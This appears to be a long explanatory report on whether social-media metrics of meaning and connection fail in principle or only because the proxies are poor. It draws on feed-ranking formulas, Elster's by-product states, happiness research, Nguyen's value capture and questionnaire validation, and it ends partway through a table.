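# Whether Metrics of Meaning and Connection Fail in Principle or Because the Proxies Are Poor

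## What it means for a metric of meaning or connection to fail

Social media platforms score every post and sort each user's feed by score. Most large platforms base the score mainly on engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and watch time. Since the late 2010s, several companies have also tried to rank posts by something closer to what people hope to get from a feed, such as contact with friends or time they do not regret. In the best-known attempt, Facebook rebuilt its News Feed in 2018 around a points system it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and angry content became more common in the feed.

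People draw opposite lessons from episodes like that one. The *in-principle view* is that no metric of meaning or connection could survive being optimized, however well it was designed and whoever ran it. The *poor-proxy view* is that past metrics failed because they were crude or shaped by revenue, and that better ones could work.

### Meaning, connection and the wish for a number

Meaning, in this dispute, is a person's sense (or the fact) that their life or activity matters, makes sense and has purpose. Psychologists have reached a tentative consensus on those three parts. *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure* defines purpose as the drive to pursue personal goals, mattering as the judgment that one's life is worth living, and coherence as an understanding of how its events fit together. *Meaning in Life Is Associated with Differing Motivations* applies the same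 account to people's reasons for using social networking sites. All three parts are judgments about long stretches of a life, while a feed ranker works with taps and seconds of viewing.

Connection is a relationship or encounter in which people matter to each other. It is easy to count how many people someone knows and how often they talk, but someone can exchange forty comments a day with strangers and have nobody to call from the hospital. The other parts of connection, which include the help people could ask of one another and the quality of their relationships, are harder to measure.

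A platform would want a number for meaning or connection partly because its software cannot compare two posts without one, and its managers cannot easily compare two versions of the software. There is also a commercial reason. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, who generally believed that many measures of content quality raise retention, the rate at which users keep coming back over weeks or months. In one Facebook test, users whose feeds were ranked with fewer measures of quality saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than other users after two years. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, argue that a company that wants its platform to last has to look past engagement.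 Several of them worked on Instagram's policies, so they have an interest in saying so, but they give a good example of a user who engages with a post only to let someone know that they have seen it.

### How a ranker turns predictions into an order

When a user opens the "For You" timeline on X, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models score the posts, filters remove those that are stale, already seen or unsafe, and a last step mixes the rest with advertisements. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this process through the code that the company released in 2025. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) reports that other platforms use much the same design, often with a final step that varies the topics and sources.

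The scoring step matters most here. For each candidate post, a model predicts the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions, such as liking it or replying to it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of action *i*, and wᵢ is the number of points the platform has attached to that action. The post with the highest score goes to the top. Instagram's feed uses a formula of this kind, which *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a value model. The live version also multiplies some groups of terms together and includes predicted quantities such as seconds of viewing.

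Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that one half of the formula, predicting a user's reaction, is a forecasting task, while the other half, setting that reaction's weight, is a judgment by the platform. Anyone with the data can check a forecast. If the model gives each post in a set a 5% chance of a reply, about one in twenty should get one. But nobody can determine from such counts how many likes a reply is worth.

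X has published the weights it uses to rank posts. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 the company cut the reply weight to 5.0. The following example uses two invented posts and, for simplicity, keeps the retweet and like weights at their 2023 values.

| | Post A: a jibe about a local election | Post B: news that a lost dog is home |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 5% | 2% |
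| Chance of a retweet | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of a like | 10% | 60% |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.745 | 0.670 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5.0 | 0.320 | 0.500 |

With the older weights, post A scores 13.5 × 0.05 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.745, and the jibe ranks first. With the newer reply weight, the dog ranks first, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips at a reply weight of exactly 11.

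Real changes to the weights can have a much smaller effect than this. When Li and Gao applied X's 2026 weights in a reconstruction of its algorithm, using posts about the 2024 US election, the posts ranked in almost the same order as before (a rank correlation of 0.995). How much a weight matters depends on how far apart the candidate posts already are.

A ranking that adds up weighted actions lets any action substitute for any other at a fixed rate. Under X's 2023 weights, 27 likes counted as much as one reply, so a post that nobody was likely to answer could still rank highly on likes alone. Li and Gao simulated an alternative that holds a post back unless it is predicted to get enough replies and quotes. This narrowed the gap in exposure between unreliable and reliable sources more than any of 2,083 settings of the weights did. They studied the credibility of sources, and only in simulation,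 but the result matters for metrics of connection too, because a ranking can go wrong in how it combines signals even if each signal is sensible.

Outsiders can rarely inspect all this. Platforms tend to change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's working code depends on a model, list, service or setting that the 2025 release left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. So when a metric disappoints, outsiders often cannot tell whether the idea or the settings were at fault.

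### Proxies, optimization and held-out measures

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Stray and colleagues think that most metrics are proxies, because a measurement rarely captures all of what people mean by a value. They define engagement this way too, as ordinary behavior on a platform that people think correlates with value to someone. That correlation with value can be weak. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

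A metric that only loosely tracks what people value can also favor content that conflicts with their values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, who filled in a survey on 19 basic human values. The researchers compared each person's answers with the posts in two feeds, one from accounts the person followed and one that the algorithm selected. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm counts those replies as interest.

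*Optimization* means choosing actions, such as the order of posts, to raise a score. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several levels at which companies do this. A metric can be a term in the ranking formula, a criterion for launching a feature after a test of a week or two, a team's goal over six to twelve months, or a headline target for the whole firm. The levels interact. Instagram, for example, tunes the weights in its formula through an automated search on live users, with the goal of raising a few headline metrics. "The platform maximizes connection" could therefore mean four different things. A proxy is under far less pressure when managers glance at it before a launch than when it is used to reorder every feed at every visit.

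Testing whether a proxy still works under optimization requires a *held-out measure*, which is a separate measure of the same good that nobody uses to train or reward the system. In this report, a metric of connection *fails* when optimization raises the metric while a held-out measure of connection stays flat or falls.

Null results are hard to interpret, though. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with its MSI ranking and a group that had gone six months without the changes. Well-being is broader than connection, and Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The survey could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

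A measure can also stop being an independent check on a system once the system is optimized for it. Platforms now commonly ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and use the predictions to rank posts. Stray and colleagues advise companies to keep checking such predictions against real answers. This catches inaccurate predictions but not a poor question. Because the question now influences the ranking, only a different measure can show whether "worth your time" still means what it did.

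Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once people treat it as a target. Stray and colleagues give the example of school tests. When scores decide which students advance, instructors start teaching to the test, and the same score comes to mean something else. On a feed, sorting by a score promotes posts that score high for any reason, good or bad, and creators who notice what rises make more of it. Goodhart's law describes only a tendency, so it can't be used to predict how far a given measure will drift or whether it will become worthless. Exam results, for example, still carry some information about what students know.

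### Three claims that often run together

People who say that a metric of meaning or connection "doesn't work" may have any of these in mind:

- *The measurement claim*: nobody can measure the good at all.
- *The optimization claim*: people can measure the good, but the measure breaks once a system works to raise it.
- *The choice claim*: people can measure the good and optimize for it too, but companies chose badly, whether from haste, ignorance or an eye on revenue.

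The same evidence often fits all of these claims, as the case of the 715 X users shows. Under the measurement claim, no signal could have stood for what those users cared about. Under the optimization claim, replies were a fair sign of interest until a ranker began optimizing for them. The choice claim gives the simplest reading, which is that X could have asked people about their values, as the researchers did, and ranked by the answers.

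The in-principle view requires the optimization claim to hold for every possible metric of meaning or connection, but it does not require the measurement claim. Its main argument is based on what the philosopher Jon Elster called by-product states, which come about only through actions done for other ends. People can still recognize such a state once they are in it. For example, a guest may accurately report, the morning after a dinner, that it left them feeling close to their friends. Accepting the measurement claim would also make the in-principle view harder to support, because if nobody can measure connection, nobody can show that a feed has damaged it.

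The poor-proxy view depends on the choice claim, so it must reject the other two. Its defenders must hold that at least one feasible measure tracks the good well enough and keeps doing so under the pressure that a feed exerts. Showing that MSI was crude, or that revenue distorted it, explains one failure but does not establish that a careful metric used by disinterested people would have worked.

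A single metric that still tracked meaning or connection under hard optimization would refute the in-principle view, whereas no number of failures could strictly refute the poor-proxy view, because someone might always find a better proxy. But the poor-proxy view should lose credibility each time a well-designed metric fails and revenue played no part in the failure.

### Failure without by-products or greed

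A third explanation, between these two, is that any incomplete proxy may fail under strong optimization, whatever good it stands for and however decent the people in charge are.

As a toy case, suppose that the benefit of an hour on a feed is proportional to conversation multiplied by attentive reading, and that the hour has ten units to divide between them. The platform measures only conversation. With two units of conversation and eight of reading, the benefit is 16. Raising conversation to five units raises the benefit to 25, so the metric appears to work. Raising it to nine lowers the benefit to 9, which is less than at the start, even though the metric has risen throughout.

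The metric in this example fails because it leaves out an ingredient and the platform then optimizes it hard. Greed plays no part, and the good is not a by-product, since a platform that counted both ingredients could aim directly at it and would settle on five units of each. The platform could therefore fix the problem either by measuring what it missed or by stopping earlier, whereas on the in-principle view a fuller metric would fail too. But real connection surely has more than two ingredients, and nobody has a complete list of them, so this explanation supports the poor-proxy view less than it might seem to. A better proxy would still be incomplete, and it would remain unclear how hard a platform could safely optimize it.

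## The argument that meaning and connection come only as by-products

Those who think metrics of connection fail in principle say that even a complete list of ingredients would not make such a metric work. They argue that people come to matter to each other while doing something else, such as running a youth team or caring for the same sick parent, and that a company that aims directly at closeness will get an imitation of it.

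Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, set out the philosophy behind this in a 1981 article, *States that are essentially by-products*, and reworked it as a chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*.

### Elster's argument

Elster's 1983 chapter defines by-product states as those that can arise only as by-products. Friendship between colleagues often arises as a by-product of work, but that alone does not make it a by-product state. Nobody can bring about a by-product state both intelligently and intentionally, because the attempt prevents it. Someone can still reach one by luck, though not in the way they planned, as when a person tries all evening to be spontaneous, gives up in disgust and then blurts out something funny.

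Elster warns of two mistakes about states that arise only as by-products. The "moral fallacy of by-products" is to pursue such a state because it is useful or desirable. The "intellectual fallacy" is to explain such a state as the result of somebody's design, when its presence is a sign that nobody was trying to produce it. A manager who finds a warm, funny discussion group on a platform and credits the ranking formula may be committing the intellectual fallacy.

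In the 1981 article, Elster calls these attempts "excess of will" and treats them as a form of hubris. One of his examples is the wish to be well known as an anonymous donor, which contradicts itself because fame would end the anonymity. Another is a writer who hopes to go down in history as a diarist of unrivaled sincerity. The problem here is subtler, because writing with posterity in mind changes what goes into the diary.

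In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton distinguishes conceptual obstacles from causal ones. The novelist Stendhal wanted to be natural and the Dadaists wanted to be spontaneous, but neither could succeed by trying, because of what "natural" and "spontaneous" mean. The obstacle to falling asleep by trying is causal. Humans might have been able to do it, but for most people, and certainly for most insomniacs, trying makes things worse. Holton treats relaxing and being modest as difficult cases that fall between the two.

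An obstacle to connection can be causal or conceptual. A causal obstacle is a fact about human beings, so its strength can vary and a good technique may get round it, as a sleeping pill does for someone who can't fall asleep by trying. A conceptual obstacle is a contradiction, which no technique can get round. Because the in-principle view covers every possible metric, it needs either a conceptual obstacle or a causal one that no design could avoid. The economist Philippe Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, reads Elster strictly, as holding that it is logically impossible for people to will themselves to be natural or spontaneous.

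Even on that reading, people can still plan to become spontaneous, though nobody can be spontaneous in the act of following an instruction to be so. A shy guest who has two drinks before a party to loosen up may well loosen up. The plan involves no contradiction, because the guest has finished planning before the joking starts.

Elster's chapter discusses this objection under the heading of technologies, by which he means indirect ways of producing what the will cannot produce on command. The classic example is Pascal's advice to unbelievers that if they take holy water and have masses said, belief will follow. In an earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster had argued that someone who decides to believe must also forget the decision. He also doubted that a person could travel to Calcutta in order to feel, and not only understand, a duty to humanity, because anyone self-centered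 enough to go for that reason would probably come home unmoved.

The political philosopher Brian Barry, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, thought Elster had overstated his case. People often manage their feelings by seeking out or avoiding upsetting experiences, and Barry saw no reason why knowing that they are doing this should spoil the effect. The two also disagreed about juries. Alexis de Tocqueville had praised jury service mainly for what it teaches jurors, and Elster commented that jurors who saw this as its main purpose would lose the benefit. Barry agreed that jurors learn only if they take the verdict seriously, but argued that they can do so while believing that this is how they will learn.

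### Older forms of the argument

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick anticipated Barry's juror example in *Methods of Ethics*. He described "the fundamental paradox of Hedonism", that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too predominant. Someone who plays a game while constantly thinking about the enjoyment never gets quite eager enough to enjoy it fully. To feel the excitement of the contest, the player has to really want to win, if only temporarily. Sidgwick found the same pattern in business, study and art, and in kindness, whose pleasures seem to depend on wanting to do good to others for their sake.

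He also wrote that the paradox is "scarcely visible" in passive sensual pleasures, and that a glutton who thinks constantly about the pleasure of eating has no less appetite for it. If that is right, the paradox should do little to hinder a feed that aims at passive amusement, but more to hinder one that aims at closeness between its users.

Sidgwick drew a milder conclusion than Elster did. He held that the pursuit of pleasure is "practically self-limiting" but not necessarily self-defeating, so a sensible hedonist puts the goal out of sight much of the time. In ordinary life the desire for pleasure alternates with other desires: a person plans the evening for the sake of enjoyment, forgets about enjoyment during the card game, and remembers it on the way home. Sidgwick made an exception for the special pleasure of complete self-sacrifice, which he thought a rational egoist would have to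 give up. Alexander Dietz's *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* states the paradox in a similarly limited form, saying that desiring *nothing other than* pleasure for its own sake can prevent a person from getting it. On that wording, wanting pleasure among other things is harmless.

The best-known version of the argument about meaning comes from Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps. In *Man's Search for Meaning*, he wrote that happiness cannot be pursued and must ensue, as a side effect of dedication to a cause or to another person. This only partly supports the in-principle view, although people often quote it for that purpose, because Frankl was writing about happiness. He thought that people could and should look for meaning, provided they looked for it in a task or a person rather than in their own feelings. He also built a method of therapy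 on this idea. A therapist who asks a despairing patient what work is still waiting to be finished is trying to help the patient find meaning, but directs the patient's attention to the work.

The example of connection that philosophers return to most often is a hospital visit in Michael Stocker's *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976), which criticizes any moral theory under which people cannot be motivated by the things the theory calls valuable. A patient recovering from a long illness is bored and low when Smith comes across town to visit yet again. The patient thanks him warmly. Smith replies that he always tries to do his duty, and the patient takes this for modesty until it becomes clear that Smith means it literally. Smith came because he judged it the right thing to do, and their friendship had little to do with it. Learning this doesn't change how long or how kind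 the visit was, but the patient has lost something.

Smith wasn't pursuing connection, so he isn't an example of someone who tried to connect and failed. His story does show that the value of a friendly act depends partly on why the person did it. A metric that counts hospital visits would include Smith's regardless of his motive.

### The argument applied to platforms

None of these writers was thinking about feeds. To get from them to a conclusion about platforms takes an argument of roughly this form:

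1. Connection exists only where people care about each other for each other's sake.
2. Nobody can come to care about someone in that way by trying to have a connection.
3. The same obstacle faces a third party who tries to bring about connection between other people.
4. Optimizing a metric of connection is trying to bring connection about.

If all four premises are true, a platform that optimizes such a metric will produce connection only by luck. The argument about meaning starts from the premise that an activity gives meaning only to people who value something in it besides the sense of meaning, and the remaining steps are the same.

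The opening premise is plausible for close friendship. Neera Badhwar Kapur's *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best* (1991) contrasts friendships that people value mainly for their usefulness with end friendships, in which each loves the other for who that person is. End friends are irreplaceable, unlike useful contacts, who can be replaced by more useful ones. But much of the connection people get from a social network is weaker than this. When a beginner gets patient advice from a stranger in a beekeeping group, the two matter to each other a little, though perhaps both care mostly about the bees. The premise applies to them only if "caring" means something quite weak, and weak caring is also easier to bring about on purpose.

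### Whether an aim can stay in the background

One objection to the second premise is that lonely people join choirs to make friends, and some succeed. Sidgwick's explanation, which follows the eighteenth-century moralist Francis Hutcheson, is that people cannot produce affection at will but can cultivate it, and that once it exists it is a desire for the other person's good, even if it began in a selfish wish for company.

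Peter Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, turned that observation into a theory. He distinguished two meanings of "hedonism". One is a way of deciding, in which a person asks before each act what would bring the most happiness. The other is a standard that a life can meet whether or not the person ever thinks about it. A *sophisticated hedonist* wants to meet the standard and stops deciding this way whenever doing so makes the standard harder to meet.

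Railton's example is a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his play. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He works at this, comes to love the sport, and plays better. He would have given up the effort if his results had not improved, and he hides none of this from himself. Railton gives a similar example of a man who sees that treating his friends as sources of happiness is keeping him from the happiness that friendship can give. He tries to pay attention to the friends themselves, which is somewhat deliberate at first but comes to him naturally in time.

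The original aim remains only as a *counterfactual condition*. The man acts for his friends' sake, but he would not live as he does if a happier life were open to him. Railton argues that this does not make his friendships fake, because almost every real commitment has conditions. A parent can be devoted to a spouse and to a child for their own sakes, even though the two commitments cannot both come first when they conflict. But Railton gives only a "qualified yes". He leaves open whether commitments that depend on a person's own happiness are the kind found in the happiest lives, and he allows that the happiest people may be those who would reject even sophisticated hedonism.

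If an aim can stay in the background in this way, then wanting connection does not rule out getting it. Defenders of the in-principle view can take an answer from Railton's critics. Kapur grants that a person might manage the psychology, but says that the problem is logical. Friends act out of friendship, and in her account they do not act even for the sake of furthering the friendship. Someone who accepts that every friendship must be justified by its contribution to the overall good has also accepted that there would be no moral reason to hesitate before sacrificing the friend if that would do more good. Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, also object to the condition placed on the friendship. Two people may have the same warm motives from day to day and still have different kinds of relationship if one of them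 is prepared to leave as soon as the friendship stops being the best option.

Elinor Mason defended Railton in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?* (1998), replying that a sensible person would foresee this. If real friendships are worth having, and being ready to drop friends whenever something better turns up would prevent them, a sensible person will not stay ready to do so.

This exchange leaves the second premise weaker than the in-principle view needs. Kapur's argument concerns people guided by the good of the whole world, which may one day require them to give up a friend. A person whose background aim is simply to have close friends faces a much smaller conflict. But the critics' point about governing conditions does apply to a ranker. A feed may show someone an old friend's posts while the predicted value of doing so is high, and stop when it drops. The friendship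 then fades because a score changed, without either friend deciding anything. A platform could adopt Mason's solution by letting users name the people whose posts always appear, whatever the score.

### Experiments on pursuing happiness

Psychologists can test how much people's efforts to find meaning or connection get in the way. Most of their experiments are about happiness, though, so these apply to connection only by analogy.

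In *The Pursuit and Assessment of Happiness Can Be Self-Defeating* (2003), Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein had people listen to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which is neither plainly cheerful nor plainly sad. They told some listeners to try to feel as happy as possible, and asked some to keep track of how happy they felt during the music. Both instructions left people less happy than simply listening did. The design separates trying to be happy from monitoring happiness, which usually go together in daily life.

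*Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (Mauss et al., 2011) reports a survey and an experiment on valuing happiness. In the survey of 59 women, those who valued happiness more had lower well-being and more symptoms of depression if they were under little stress, but there was no such link among those under heavy stress. In the experiment, 69 women watched a happy or a sad film clip, some of them after reading an invented newspaper article in praise of happiness. The article made women feel less happy after the happy clip, apparently because they were disappointed with their own reaction, and made no difference after the sad one. This fits the paradox well, since the harm appeared just when happiness was within reach. But each of the four conditions had only about 17 women, too few to give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

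In a follow-up, *The Pursuit of Happiness Can Be Lonely* (2012), Mauss and colleagues found that people who valued happiness more reported more loneliness in two weeks of daily diaries, and that leading people to value happiness in the laboratory made them feel lonelier. The researchers suggest that people who pursue a good for themselves neglect the people around them. If so, the harm comes from focusing on oneself, and we can't infer from this result what happens to people who aim at closeness with others.

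Other studies have found that trying can help. In *Trying to Be Happier Really Can Work* (2013), Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon gave some listeners Stravinsky and others an upbeat piece by Aaron Copland. People who both heard the cheerful music and tried to feel happier ended up in the best moods. Trying may therefore backfire mainly when the means are poor. Brett Ford and colleagues (2015) found that the motivation to pursue happiness was associated with lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in Russia and East Asia, where people were more likely to pursue happiness through other people. Julia Rohrer and colleagues (2018) asked 1,178 German adults what they could do to become more satisfied with their lives. Those who named something social, such as seeing more of their family, were more satisfied a year later, partly because they had spent more time with others, while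 those who named only other things were no more satisfied. People who make social plans may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the plans caused the improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that deliberate pursuit always fails.

*Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (2024), by Felicia Zerwas and colleagues, separates two attitudes that the questionnaire used by Mauss's group had mixed together. The first, which the paper calls aspiring to happiness, is considering happiness important. The second, concern, is worrying about whether one is happy enough. Across student and community samples totaling 1,815 people, concern was associated with lower well-being, both at the time and later, while aspiring was not. Diaries suggested that this was partly because people high in concern felt bad about their own feelings during events that should have been pleasant.

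So wanting happiness seems mostly harmless, but monitoring it seems harmful. If the same is true of connection, the second premise is too strong, because a person could want close friends and get them as long as they did not keep evaluating the friendships. Platforms would also have reason to be wary of showing users a weekly connection score, since that encourages the kind of monitoring associated with lower well-being in these samples. This concern would not apply to a ranker that uses the score without showing it to users.

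### Whether the obstacle reaches a designer

A platform tries to get its users to befriend each other, so the in-principle view holds only if the obstacle to deliberately producing by-product states also applies to producing them in other people. In his chapter, Elster did extend his argument to attempts to produce these states in others, either by command or by behavior meant to impress them.

The order "Be spontaneous!" fails because the other person can only obey it, and obedience is not spontaneous. Behavior meant to impress fails when the audience notices the effort. Elster argues against the reply that a good enough faker could hide the effort. In both cases, the other person has to respond to the one who is trying, either by acting on the order or by admiring the performer. But someone who introduces two acquaintances and leaves the room doesn't need either response from them.

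Elster's largest example is a political system so irrational that whatever its government tries to do is thwarted, and any successes it can claim were unintended. Such failures need not involve by-product states, so the example may not be the warning to platforms that it appears to be. Officials who report what their superiors want to hear will ruin a plan to grow more wheat, which can be produced deliberately, as easily as a plan to increase trust.

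In one invented case, the organizer of a monthly dinner wants strangers to become friends. She seats a nurse who repairs old radios beside a retired engineer who collects them, and a month later she asks both whether they have been in touch. She uses what she learns about which pairs got on to plan the next seating. She is therefore aiming at connection, measuring it and adjusting what she does to get more of it. But the nurse's reason to talk to the engineer is their shared interest in radios, not the organizer's aim.

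In the other case, an app rewards its users with a streak, a count of consecutive days on which they have sent a friend a supportive message. Suppose that a woman used to get ten such messages a month from an old friend, each sent because something had happened to her. Now that he is keeping a streak, she gets thirty. Ten are still sent out of concern, but she can't tell which, so the chance that any given message was is only one in three. The number of messages has tripled, but each has lost most of its value as a sign that her friend was thinking of her. The friend may be worse off too, because when he sends a message at five to midnight, he is thinking about the streak. This is a small instance of what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simplified metric replaces a person's own richer values.

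The streak has made a friend resemble Stocker's Smith, and the dinner has not. The cases differ in where people's reasons for acting come from. A dinner organizer who paid her guests for every phone number they exchanged would get the same results as the app. An app that reminded a user that a friend's operation was on Tuesday would be closer to the dinner, since it would give the user a fact about the friend and let the user decide what to do.

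The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. A third party can deliberately bring about connection by changing whom people meet or what they know about each other. The attempt fails, or at least makes the resulting connection less valuable, when it supplies people's motive for connecting. Guests might feel differently if they learned how carefully the host had planned the seating, and experiments could test this. But most people who accept a dinner invitation already assume that the host hopes they will get along.

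### Aiming, optimizing and measuring

Ordering a feed by predicted reactions looks more like the seating plan than the streak. It determines whose news a user sees, but users who reply do so for their own reasons. It is a weak defense of platforms to say that a ranker doesn't literally try to do anything because software has no intentions, since the people who choose the metric do have them. A better defense is that the dinner organizer also optimizes, by keeping the arrangements that worked and dropping the others. If that counts as trying to bring about connection, the fourth premise is true but doesn't show that optimizing for connection must fail, because trying in that way can succeed.

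Measuring a state is different from aiming at it. An insomniac cannot fall asleep by trying, yet a sleep clinic can record when the patient fell asleep and use the recordings to choose a treatment. An observer who commits Elster's intellectual fallacy has likewise noticed the state correctly and is wrong only about its cause. Psychologists already score the presence of meaning separately from the search for it, in the Meaning in Life Questionnaire. The method of measurement still matters, because in Schooler and colleagues' study, people who had to track their feelings during the music enjoyed it less. Asking a sample of users the next day should disturb them less than asking everyone during the conversation.

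A better argument for the in-principle view remains, and it concerns what happens as optimization intensifies. The dinner organizer would refuse to pay for phone numbers because she understands what she wants. An automated search through ranking weights and product features keeps whatever raises the score, and streaks, badges and nagging reminders often raise a count of supportive messages more easily than good introductions do. Once users know that comforting replies lift a post, some will write them for that reason, so a ranking that at first influenced only who met whom also starts to influence why they write to each other.

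This is a causal obstacle in Holton's sense, so its strength depends on the design. It is weaker when the platform hides the metric from users or doesn't reward them for the behavior the metric counts. It would also be weaker if tripling the number of messages didn't raise the app's score, which would require a measure that scores ten messages sent out of concern above thirty sent mostly for a badge.

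## Whether meaning and connection can be measured at scale

To score ten messages sent out of concern above thirty sent for a badge, a platform would have to know why people wrote them. A mutual friend might know, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't consult mutual friends at that scale. In his work on value capture, C. Thi Nguyen bases a second argument against metrics on difficulties like this. The argument applies equally to goods that people can pursue directly, such as fitness, because it does not depend on the goods being by-products of other activities. Psychologists can reply that they have measured meaning and loneliness with questionnaires for decades and have checked how well the questionnaires work.

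### Value capture

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's long-planned European vacation with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and canceled dinners when they had not yet met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that the friends never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything else they cared about.

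He defines *value capture* by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present an explicit, usually simplified version of one of those values. That version, unaltered, then comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life. Value capture can be voluntary, as it is for many Fitbit buyers. The definition excludes people who use a metric as a rough guide and stop every few months to ask whether it is doing them any good.

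The simplification comes from what institutions need. Nguyen borrows the example of the hide from the historian Theodore Porter. A hide was an old English unit of land, enough to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. Only local people could say how much land made a hide. A distant government could not administer such a unit, so acres, which anyone can measure, replaced it. An official in the capital can learn from acreage exactly how much land there is, but very little about whether a family could live on it.

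Like that official, a company that compares two versions of a feed in forty countries needs a number that staff in every office will compute and read in the same way. It therefore counts things that look alike everywhere, such as replies. A reply that ended a ten-year silence between brothers counts the same as any other.

People adopt such institutional numbers as their own goals. Nguyen suggests this is partly because numbers are easy to take in, and people tend to believe what they take in easily. A standard goal is also easy to defend to others. He draws on a study of American law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. The schools were responding to ordinary incentives when they tried to raise their rank, because donations and applications fell when it dropped. But most applicants seemed to care about rank for its own sake, and no longer asked themselves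 what they wanted from a legal education.

According to Nguyen, people who adopt a metric as given lose the chance to fit their values to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he pursued the usual goal of harder and harder climbs and was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control, and came home restored. Nguyen takes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram the idea that people learn what to value by living under a goal for a while and noticing how it goes. Someone who adopts a metric as given has stopped making such adjustments, and can't adjust the metric either. A Fitbit user, for example, can't change how the device counts steps.

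Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) takes the argument to a wider audience. According to the University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen's New Book 'The Score'* (2026), he argues that institutions systematically limit the data they collect, and that machine-learning programs trained on the data are likely to inherit the limits. For instance, a program that predicts student success from graduation rates does not account for curiosity. Nguyen also asks why scores are fun in games and deadening in bureaucracies. This may be partly because players can drop a game's goals when the game ends.

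### Which steps survive an accurate metric

Nguyen anticipates the proposal to choose better metrics, and answers that the features that make a metric useful to an institution also make it bad to adopt as a personal value. One way to test his argument is to ask how much of it would still hold if a platform could give each user a perfectly accurate weekly figure for the connection in their life.

The figure would still leave out context, since a correct total doesn't show which friendship is in trouble. But it could be accurate, just as a bathroom scale can give the right weight without measuring muscle. The missing context therefore limits what a metric can be used for, but doesn't necessarily make it misleading.

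A better metric would be at least as attractive, and perhaps more so, because people would have better reason to trust it. The harm of letting someone else define one's values would also remain. Somebody at the company would have to decide what counts as connection before anyone could compute the figure. A woman who lives by the figure adopts that person's definition, and even if it matches her own today, she no longer revises it as her life changes.

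An accurate measure would prevent most of the damage in Nguyen's examples. The couple with the Fitbits missed dinner with a friend because step counts are a poor proxy for a good vacation. If they had been captured by an accurate measure of connection instead, they would have gone. The poor-proxy view can explain this damage without Nguyen's account.

Value capture also requires somebody to adopt the metric as a value, so it can affect staff who work with a score but not users who never see it. Nguyen describes *application capture*, in which people go on describing their values as before but use a metric to make each practical decision. A product team might sincerely say that it cares about friendship while approving every launch based on one number. Such a team would be slow to notice if the number stopped reflecting friendship. Nguyen also points out that careful warnings offer little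 protection. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index published it with a long explanation that it was a gross oversimplification, but governments pursued higher rankings anyway, even though no reward was attached.

Nguyen's conclusion is milder than the view that such metrics fail in principle. In the preprint's abstract, he accepts that for some goals, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, the benefits of coordinating around one precise figure outweigh the drawbacks. He proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values at the largest scale and others in small groups or alone. Friendship seems to be a value to pursue at the small scale. That is a good reason not to govern it by one company's number, though the number could still be correct.

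### How psychologists validate a scale

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers cannot check a questionnaire against the true amount of meaning in someone's life, so they work out how its scores should behave if it does measure meaning, then see whether they behave that way. Scores should be fairly steady from month to month. They should also correlate with other measures of meaning (convergent validity) and correlate less with measures of other things, such as cheerfulness (discriminant validity).

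Steger, Frazier and colleagues (2006), in *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, built a widely used scale in this way. They wrote 83 statements, kept 44 that seemed clear and specific, and gave these to 151 students. The answers fell mainly into two groups, one about having meaning and one about looking for it. After dropping statements that fitted neither group well, they had five for each:

| Subscale | Sample statements |
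|---|---|
| Presence | "I understand my life's meaning"; "My life has a clear sense of purpose" |
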